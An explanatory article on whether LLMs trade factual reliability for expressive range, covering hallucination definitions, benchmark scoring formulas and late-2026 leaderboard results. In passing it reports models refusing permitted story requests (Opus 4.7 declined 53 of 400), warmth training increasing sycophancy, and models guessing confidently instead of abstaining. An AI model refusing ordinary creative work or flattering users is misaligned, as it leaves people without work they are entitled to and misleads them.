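# Hallucination and creative writing in large language models: is there a trade-off between factual reliability and expressive range?

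## What hallucination and expressive range mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, draft letters, write stories and talk through their troubles. The models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident, well-formed prose as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Many users, and some of the people who build the models, believe that the models that write best also make up the most, and that making a model more factual makes it duller. This belief combines several claims that need separate evidence, and the terms "hallucination" and "creativity" each have more than one meaning.

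### How a language model writes

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the next one. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In his November 2023 essay *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown gives the example "the tail that wags the …". Most people would say "dog", but other words are possible, and the right choice depends on what the writer is trying to do. How often the program picks an unlikely token depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

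The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that text labels a statement as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday appears rarely or never in the training text, the model gives many dates about the same probability, and the program draws one. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and got three different dates, all wrong.

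Developers then train the model further. They fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, and use preference training to push it towards answers that people, or a model that predicts their preferences, rate higher. Both change the probabilities, sometimes greatly, but the model still draws one token at a time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that, in one family of open models, this later training makes outputs less varied than the original model's.

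A language model uses the same procedure to produce a true sentence, a false one or a line of a ballad. In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, concluded that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people apply the word only when the output turns out to be false (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2023). Research on the models' internal states partly supports him. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that false answers based on a learned association with the subject produced internal states much like those of true answers. (Naming a country's most famous city as its capital would be an error of this sort.) False answers without such an association were easier to distinguish from true ones.

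### The two forms of hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations that had little or no connection to the source text. Researchers working on summarization then used it for any content in a summary that the source document did not support, even if that content was true. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

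Their examples show both forms. In one, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the model contradicts this source by writing in its summary that the company beat expectations. In the other, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature makes a false claim about the world by naming Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse.

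The two forms can conflict. Suppose a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to require testers to specify a standard of truth for every test. The tester chooses a reference world (a document, an encyclopedia, the position on a chessboard), decides how much of it the model can see, and sets a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. These choices define a truth function T, which marks each claim c in an output y for the input x as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one c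 in C(y), the set of its claims.

This definition is narrower than common usage in two ways. It counts a claim that nobody can check against the reference as unknown rather than as a hallucination, whereas older work on summaries would have counted unsupported additions as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues also exclude cases where the model's internal picture is sound but its training has rewarded confident guessing. The broader sense is better for comparing models as people use them, because a wrong date misleads a reader whatever the cause. In that sense, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the source the model was given does not support.

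A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something specific. Bown asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the …". The model gave a full title with the subtitle "Evolution by Any Other Name?", which belongs to a different paper. The alternative to guessing is abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer.

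### Why fiction is not hallucination

The words "presented as fact" exclude fiction from the definition. Researchers who classify errors make the same distinction. *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, excludes "artistic or creative fiction" from its category of fabricated facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional entities as neither true nor false in the real world.

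In Liu and colleagues' terms, one could say that a request for a story changes the reference world. The story can then include a street that appears on no map, but it is still an error if a detective's eyes are blue in the first chapter and brown in the fifth. The same sentence can be an error in one context and acceptable in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, as though it were a real place. The model answers "Freedstadt", even though a document in its context says that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. That answer is an error, but it would be acceptable in a script for a sequel.

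The two cases differ in the request and in how the answer is presented. The model's internal representations would distinguish them less clearly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that giving a model a persona to play only partly shifts its internal representation of what is true.

### What "expressive" covers

Expressive range covers writing quality, diversity and warmth. Writing quality is how highly readers or judges rate a single piece of creative or emotional writing. Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ across repeats of the same request. Warmth is a property of replies to a person. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signals of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

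A model can have one of these without the others. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems, and one family of models opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Someone who reads only one poem cannot see this repetition and may well like the poem. The models did not lack vocabulary. Even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed nearly 3,800, but the most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes. The figure was 12% in a sample of 1,442 published human poems, though this comparison is rough because the sample is small and published poets are not average writers.

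Diversity is also not good in itself, since nonsense can be very diverse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models with little or no post-training were more varied on a raw count, but models with more post-training were more varied when quality was taken into account.

In work on language models, "fluency" usually means smooth, grammatical prose, but in creativity research it means the number of ideas a person produces. A typical creativity test asks for as many answers as possible to an open question. Scorers count fluency alongside originality (how rare the answers are), flexibility (how many categories they span) and elaboration (how detailed they are), as Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*. Fluency in this sense reveals little about a model. *A Comparative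 Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) dropped it from its scoring because models return exactly as many answers as the test requests, however large the number.

### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

In February 2023, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, was making things up. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, wrote "Hallucinations = creativity", as Willison recorded. Developers could clamp down on hallucination, Parakhin wrote, but the result was "super-boring", a chatbot that answered "I don't know" all the time or only read out search results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument that September in an interview, Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said that much of the value of these systems has to do with their hallucinating, and that a model that never goes beyond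 what is 100% certain "won't have the magic that people like so much".

The dullness that both remarks describe comes largely from models abstaining instead of answering. That is a drawback when someone wants an answer, but a request for a sonnet gives a model little to abstain from. Altman also wanted models to be "creative when you want and factual when you want", which assumes that the two can be separated.

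Mukherjee and Chang (2023), in *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI*, argue that a language model has to balance novelty and usefulness, the two qualities that creativity research commonly uses to define a creative product. They reason that the model learns from examples and has no explicit rules that separate fact from invention. Too much weight on novelty leads to hallucination, and they imagine a model that writes an article about "underwater cities" built from a corrosion-resistant material that does not exist. If the model puts too much weight on usefulness, the result is memorization, in which it recites its training text. Their imagined example is a model that opens a new story with the first words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

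Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it depends on treating "useful" as equivalent to "true". Novelty and usefulness do seem to conflict. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between originality and utility ratings for answers to a standard test of creative thinking, which asks for new uses of everyday objects. But an impractical use for a brick is not a false statement, and a wrong birthday is false without being original in any interesting way. The underwater city is also ambiguous, because invented material is what the reader expects in a piece of speculation but is a fabrication in an engineering report.

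Jiang and colleagues went further in 2024 and asked whether hallucination might be a source of creativity. As historical parallels, they note that scholars first dismissed Copernicus's sun-centred system as an error and that Alexander Fleming found penicillin by accident. Neither case fits well, because Copernicus's claim was true and Fleming's accident involved no false statement. The survey's practical proposal is more persuasive. A model should first generate freely, and a second stage should then evaluate the results, discard the harmful ones and keep what is valuable. Jiang and colleagues concede that research on the link between hallucination and creativity is still limited.

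Bown had already objected to Altman's view. Bown describes creative work as a kind of search that needs both generation and evaluation. People in a brainstorming session suspend judgement only temporarily, and they can explore ideas without mistaking them for facts, so creativity doesn't excuse inaccuracy. One of Bown's examples is a supermarket's recipe app that proposed an original recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have given off chlorine gas.

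Bown and the survey are closer than their titles suggest, since both favor free generation followed by a check. They disagree about whether an idea that nobody has yet presented as fact should be called a hallucination. If it should not, much of the survey's argument becomes an argument for diversity and no longer involves error.

### Three claims in one

The popular belief contains three claims:

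- (a) Turning one model's settings towards variety raises its errors.
- (b) Training a model to be more expressive raises its errors.
- (c) Across models, the better writers hallucinate more.

Each can be true without the others. For example, two models, one a plain writer and the other a gifted one, might answer the same 100 factual questions. The numbers below are hypothetical counts of wrong answers.

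| | Plain writer | Gifted writer | Gifted writer, set for more variety | Gifted writer, after more expressive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only (a) holds | 20 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Only (b) holds | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Only (c) holds | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the first two rows, changing the gifted writer's settings or training makes it worse, but it still makes fewer errors than the plain writer. In the last row, it makes more errors than the plain writer, but not because of its settings or the extra training.

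Each of these rows is plausible. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in Communications of the ACM, notes that a model can hallucinate even at a low temperature if it gives the wrong tokens a higher probability. Lowering the temperature does not fix such errors. On (b), Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to reply more warmly and saw wrong answers rise by about 7 percentage points on average. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, they found no such consistent rise. These results concern warmth and do not show what training for better prose or more variety would do. On (c), models can differ in their errors for reasons unrelated to style. OpenAI compares two of its own models that got nearly the same share of a fact quiz right, but one gave almost three times as many wrong answers because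 it hardly ever abstained.

Microsoft's response to the complaints about Bing shows how hard the claims are to separate in practice. In early March 2023 it gave users a choice of three conversation styles. According to BGR's *You Can Now Tell Bing To Either Be More Entertaining Or Precise When It Talks To You*, the company described Creative answers as "original and imaginative" and Precise ones as "factual and concise". The news site OnMSFT reported that when someone asked Parakhin how the styles differed, he said there were "multiple changes", including different prompts and differently fine-tuned models. A user who found more errors in Creative answers than in Precise ones could not have told whether the prompts or the fine-tuning had caused them.

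## How hallucination is measured, and where models stand

To find out whether models that write better also hallucinate more, researchers need an error count for each model, and that count depends heavily on the test. A model that answers from memory makes different mistakes from one that summarizes a document or searches the web. Testers also disagree about how to score a model that declines to answer.

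### AA-Omniscience: recall from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures models' knowledge and how often they give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced the test in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

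Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that an automated agent draws the test's questions from authoritative publications, then revises or discards unsuitable ones. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had too many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the question tested familiarity with one source more than knowledge of the subject. The developers also check that the questions are hard by trying them on leading models, so error rates on this test are probably well above what people see with everyday questions.

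The model receives only the question, with no documents or web search. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

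Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. The test then has three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), or percent correct minus percent incorrect

Artificial Analysis calls the second measure simply the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misread. Its denominator leaves out the correct answers, so a rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are wrong. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions (the overall error share), multiply the conditional rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

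- Overall error share = conditional rate × (1 − accuracy)

Two models with nearly the same net score show how much it matters to convert the conditional rate into a share of all questions. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68.4% of the questions correctly and had a conditional rate of about 70%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (70% of the remaining 31.6%). Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 48.3% correctly and had a conditional rate of 4.3%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 2% (4.3% of the remaining 51.7%).

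Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 would get 684 right and 221 wrong, with 95 partial answers or abstentions. Argon would get 483 right and 22 wrong, with 495 partial answers or abstentions. Fable 5.1 answers about 200 more questions correctly and Argon makes about a tenth as many errors, but their net scores are nearly equal, at 46.3 and 46.1, because each wrong answer cancels one right answer.

The tie depends on the chosen weighting of right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the conditional rate a weight of 5%, which earns Argon about 9.6 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.3. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 is well ahead. Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

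### Why a low conditional rate can mislead

An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis rankings listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Judging by its name, the model has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong, and a small model would get many wrong. The rate doesn't measure how many useful answers the model gives.

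A model with a low conditional rate can still be wrong often. The next table uses results from the test's original 6,000 questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Conditional rate | Wrong, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
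| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

Haiku and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of the questions, although Fable 5.1's conditional rate was nearly three times as high. Haiku declined to answer most of the questions it couldn't get right, but there were so many of them that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't get right, but there were far fewer of them. Comparing only the conditional rates would make Fable 5.1 look far less reliable than Haiku, while comparing only the overall error shares would hide how rarely Fable 5.1 declines to answer when it can't answer correctly.

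Both measures are useful for studying a possible trade-off, as long as each comparison uses the same measure throughout. The conditional rate describes how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, while the overall error share describes how often someone asking these questions gets a false answer.

Accuracy and the conditional rate also move separately from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions. It answered slightly more of them correctly than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its conditional rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes canceled out in the net score. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, the conditional rate fell from 92% to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy, so a company can evidently make a model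 guess much less without reducing its knowledge.

Knowledge seems to depend more on size. Among models with published weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) generally finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on this test. Size has predicted the net score less well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, in the first results, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. If a large model writes well and knows a lot, size is one possible reason for both.

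### Where models stood in autumn 2026

The table below gives results on the current questions as of November 1, 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra, whose figures are from the original set. Words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Dashes mark figures missing from Artificial Analysis' headline results.

| Model | Laboratory | Correct | Conditional rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Net score |
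|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | at most 66% | — | at most 18% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 68.4% | 70% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | 48.3% | 4.3% | 2% | 46 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | — | 14% | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, original questions | OpenAI | — | 51% (max) | — | 44 (high) |

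Carbon's accuracy follows from its other two figures. If n is the net score and h the conditional rate, both as fractions, then accuracy is (n + h) / (1 + h), here 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%. The limits for Opus 5.5 follow from the accuracy ranking, in which the same model at a slightly lower effort setting placed third with 66%.

Carbon's results suggest that a model can know more without guessing more. It answers about ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, and its overall error share is only about 5%. Fable 5.1 answers roughly ten points more correctly than Carbon, but its error share is 22%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show what would happen if Google pushed Carbon to answer more questions.

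Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, later in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first in general ability. Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI has replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier models' scores don't carry over to these new ones, because the conditional rate can change substantially in one release. It fell from 92% to 51% at OpenAI and rose by a smaller amount at Anthropic.

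Scores have climbed quickly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. By September 2026, the leader on the same questions, GPT-6 Astra, scored 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Most models scored lower on the new set because the questions had changed, so results on the two sets are not directly comparable.

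The company publishes some of the questions, so developers could train on them, but there is little sign of this so far. When the new version launched, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

Each row in the table describes a product as customers use it, which may involve more than one model. Anthropic's Fable models pass some requests that trigger safety checks to an older Claude Opus model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Unless the developer recommends another temperature, Artificial Analysis uses 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for those that reason before answering. It tests each model at only one temperature, so the rankings can't show whether a model makes more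 errors at higher temperatures.

The model with the best overall score on the test is not necessarily the best in every field. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus was best on law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science.

### SimpleQA Verified: short questions, another formula

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified* in 2025 as a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA test. The original has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Some of its reference answers were wrong, some questions nearly repeated others, and a few topics dominated. The Google team cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected the problems it found.

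The task closely resembles AA-Omniscience. The model answers from memory, and a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions are closer to trivia than to professional knowledge, and there is no grade for a partly correct answer. The headline score also differs. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among those attempted. With N questions in total this comes to

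- F1 = 2c / (N + c + i)

This formula penalizes wrong answers less than the net score does. If two models had the same results on these questions as Fable 5.1 and Argon had on AA-Omniscience, with partial answers counted as not attempted, they would score about 72 and 64, respectively. The first model would lead clearly despite making ten times as many errors, whereas the two nearly tie on the net score. Anyone comparing "factuality scores" from two tests therefore needs to check how each score is calculated.

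### Vectara and FACTS: faithfulness to a document

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard for the other form of hallucination, unfaithfulness to a source. It asks each model to summarize documents using only the facts in the text. A classifier (a smaller model trained for this one job) checks each summary against its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it finds inconsistent. Refusals don't count as errors, and Vectara separately reports how often each model produced a summary.

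As in the older research on summaries, a true statement counts as an error if the document does not support it. The test also does not measure the quality of the summary, and Vectara acknowledges that a program that only copied sentences from the document would score perfectly. This matters for expressive writing because a model that rephrases freely risks errors that a copying model avoids, and it gets no credit for better prose.

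GPT-5's measured hallucination rate varies widely between tests. In August 2025, Vectara measured a rate of 1.4%, among the better results at the time. Three months later, on AA-Omniscience, the same model at its high setting had a conditional rate of 81%. Part of the gap comes from different denominators, since Vectara's figure is a share of all summaries and the conditional rate is a share of only the questions that the model failed to get right. But even as a share of all questions, GPT-5's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience came to 49%.

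The rest of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. A summarizer is given every fact it needs and only has to avoid changing them or adding others. On AA-Omniscience, the model has to answer from memory and recognize when it lacks the answer. GPT-5 was good at staying close to a short text but bad at recognizing gaps in its knowledge.

Even the good result on summaries depended on which documents were used. Vectara's original set consisted mostly of short news articles. In November 2025 the company introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 documents, some of them very long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5, had hallucination rates above 10% on this set. Vectara's hypothesis is that models that reason at length may add their own inferences instead of sticking to the text, but longer documents also offer more chances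 for ordinary mistakes.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS* leaderboard (2025) tests four kinds of factuality and averages the results into an overall score. The model answers questions from memory in one part, with a search tool in another, and about images in a third. In the fourth, it writes a long answer that a supplied document must support.

The document part of FACTS closes the loophole in Vectara's test. Judges first check whether the response does what the user asked, and an evasive or empty answer fails even if the document supports every word. This makes FACTS a better guide to usefulness but a less direct measure of hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro led the first results in December 2025 with 68.8%. The remaining 31% is not a hallucination rate, because it includes incomplete answers, misread images and failed searches as well as false statements. The average can also hide uneven performance,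 as with GPT-5, which was strong with documents and weak from memory.

### HalluHard: conversations, with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in longer conversations, because people rarely ask a chatbot just one short question. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming, and continues with follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web, opens the cited sources, including full papers, and checks whether they support what the model wrote.

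A model can get a citation wrong in two ways. It may cite a source that does not exist, which is fabrication in the strict sense, or it may cite a real source that does not support the claim, as when it cites an actual court decision but misstates the holding. The second error is harder for a reader to catch because looking up the title seems to confirm the claim.

Web search greatly reduced hallucination, but even the best configuration in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Search was much better at preventing invented references than misdescribed ones. This fits the summary test results. A model that has found the right document must still report it faithfully, which is hard when the document is a long legal judgment or medical guideline. In longer conversations, models could also base later answers on an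 earlier mistake.

These figures are from early 2026, and the models tested have since had several successors, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The design is still informative because it compares the same model with and without search, rather than two different models.

Recall still matters when a model can search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return accurate information about the wrong thing. A model also has to detect that it may lack a fact before it looks it up. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low conditional rate may suit systems with search tools.

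In some newer tests, a hallucination can fail a whole piece of work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test from the software company Harvey, models use source documents to complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade the work against a list of criteria and check it for hallucinations. Work that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination receives no credit. In the net score of AA-Omniscience, by contrast, 20 correct citations would outweigh an invented one by 19 points.

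## How creative and emotional writing is measured, and where models stand

Hallucination tests check a model's claims against a reference, such as an answer key, a document or a web page. A short story or a message of condolence has no answer key, so testers collect opinions instead, usually about which of two pieces is better, and combine thousands of them into a score. Some ask the public, some use other language models, and some pay professional writers. These judges' preferences differ, so a model can come near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another.

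### Arena: votes by the public

Arena is a website where anyone can type a request and read answers from two anonymous models. The site reveals the models' names after the visitor votes for the better answer. It ranks models by these votes and keeps a separate ranking for creative writing.

To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It looks for the set of ratings R that best predicts the votes, on the assumption that model A beats model B with probability

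- P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only differences between ratings matter. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they are linked through comparisons with other models.

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with 1,525 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,521, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon tied at 1,518. By the rating formula, Fable 5.2 should win about 50.6% of its contests with Argon, a margin too small for readers to notice. It leads the 15th-place model by 43 points, which corresponds to an expected 56% of the votes. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, with 1,266 points, should still beat Fable 5.2 almost one time in five.

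The top 15 all come from Anthropic, Google or Meta. Newer models do not always rank higher. Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 71st, ahead of GPT-5.1 (83rd) and GPT-5 (163rd).

Votes also reflect more than writing quality. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena at the time, estimated how much an answer's length and formatting influenced voters and removed that effect from the ratings. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. This correction is easier to justify for a coding question than for a story. Bold type and bullet points have little to do with a story's quality, but its length can affect how good it is.

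Surge AI, which sells data to AI laboratories, objects that Arena's voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison. That favors confident, polished prose over coherence and restraint, which take longer to judge. A hurried voter can easily miss one kind of error that Surge AI describes, in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair.

Companies can also influence the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates ratings even if every version is equally good, because each measurement contains some luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the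 ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, which is twice the gap between first and fourth place on the creative-writing board.

Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received far more data from the site than others did, which they could use to train models to suit its voters' preferences. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top. The version that Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. Willison was already suspicious of the rankings because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was only 20th. These criticisms concern Arena as a whole in early 2025, and they do not show that any current leader in creative writing reached its position unfairly.

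### Model judges: EQ-Bench and Mazur's stories

Collecting human opinions takes time and money, so many testers use a language model as the judge. One of the best-known tests of this kind is Creative Writing v3, from the website EQ-Bench. A Japanese guide, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), quotes the site's explanation that the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the previous version. The new prompts therefore target tasks models do badly, such as humor, romance, unusual first-person narrators, and keeping track of where people and objects are.

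The test has four steps:

1. The model writes three responses to each of 32 prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes 96 pieces.
2. The judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, scores each piece against a rubric (a list of criteria). These scores give the model a provisional rating.
3. The judge compares the model's pieces with those of its neighbors in the ranking, on nine criteria that include originality, coherence and avoiding clichés. It marks the winner on each with one to five plus signs, depending on the margin.
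4. A program converts the wins and margins into a rating, and the comparisons continue until the rating settles.

EQ-Bench also compares pieces side by side because rubric scores bunch together at the top, where direct comparisons still separate the models. To keep the scale steady as new models arrive, it fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1,500 points and the small Ministral 3B at 200.

EQ-Bench tries to correct for some of the judge's known weaknesses. It cuts responses to 4,000 characters so that extra length doesn't raise their scores, and two of the nine criteria penalize showy vocabulary and "poetic overload". It does not correct for the possibility that the judge, Claude, gives higher scores to Claude's own writing or to the stock phrases that language models overuse. Separate columns count those phrases and other repeated wording.

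Lech Mazur's story benchmark uses tighter instructions. In the original version, which Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes, each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements:

- a character, an object and a core concept
- an attribute, an action and a method
- a setting and a timeframe
- a motivation and a tone

Seven model judges answered 16 questions about each story, covering its craft and how well it incorporated the ten required elements. The final score was an average from 0 to 10. Every model got the same elements, so none benefited from an easier prompt. However, the score mixes two different skills, telling a good story and following awkward instructions.

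Mazur has since replaced the 0–10 grades with comparisons between pairs of stories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then stopped updating its copy of the results because the new ratings depend on which other models are in the pool. A model's rating can therefore change even when its stories have not.

In Mazur's April 2026 ranking of 23 models, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting came first, Claude Opus 4.7 third and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th. Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 story requests, and the ranking counts only the stories it completed. A writer who wants every request answered would therefore find Opus 4.7 less useful than its rank suggests.

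### Professional writers: Hemingway-bench

Surge AI's ranking, *Hemingway-bench*, relies on more skilled readers who take more time, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of responses, scoring each response as a whole and on eight separate qualities. The prompts ask for writing such as bedtime stories, emails to landlords and a poem in the style of the 1950s Beats.

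In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the 35 models with 1,118 points, ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash (1,075) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,069). Fable 5's lead is fairly secure, since its margin of error only just touches the next model's. The order below it is much less certain, because the margin for Gemini 3.6 Flash overlaps with those of the next 12 models.

The next table compares these results with Arena's. It lists Arena's four leaders, which are too new for the August ranking, and then some of the models that both boards cover. The two scales are unrelated, so only the models' order is comparable. The effort settings also sometimes differ between the boards.

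| Model | Arena, creative writing, November 22, 2026 (425 models) | Surge AI, Hemingway-bench, August 2026 (35 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st (1,525) | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd (1,521) | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3rd (1,518) | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4th (1,518) | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6th (1,501) | 1st (1,118) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7th (1,498) | 10th (1,046) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11th (1,489) | 12th (1,038) |
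| Gemini 3 Pro | 14th (1,484) | 8th (1,054) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27th | 17th (1,015) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35th | 9th (1,053) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96th | 32nd (915) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 128th | 22nd (993) |
| GPT-5.2 | 145th | 30th (955) |
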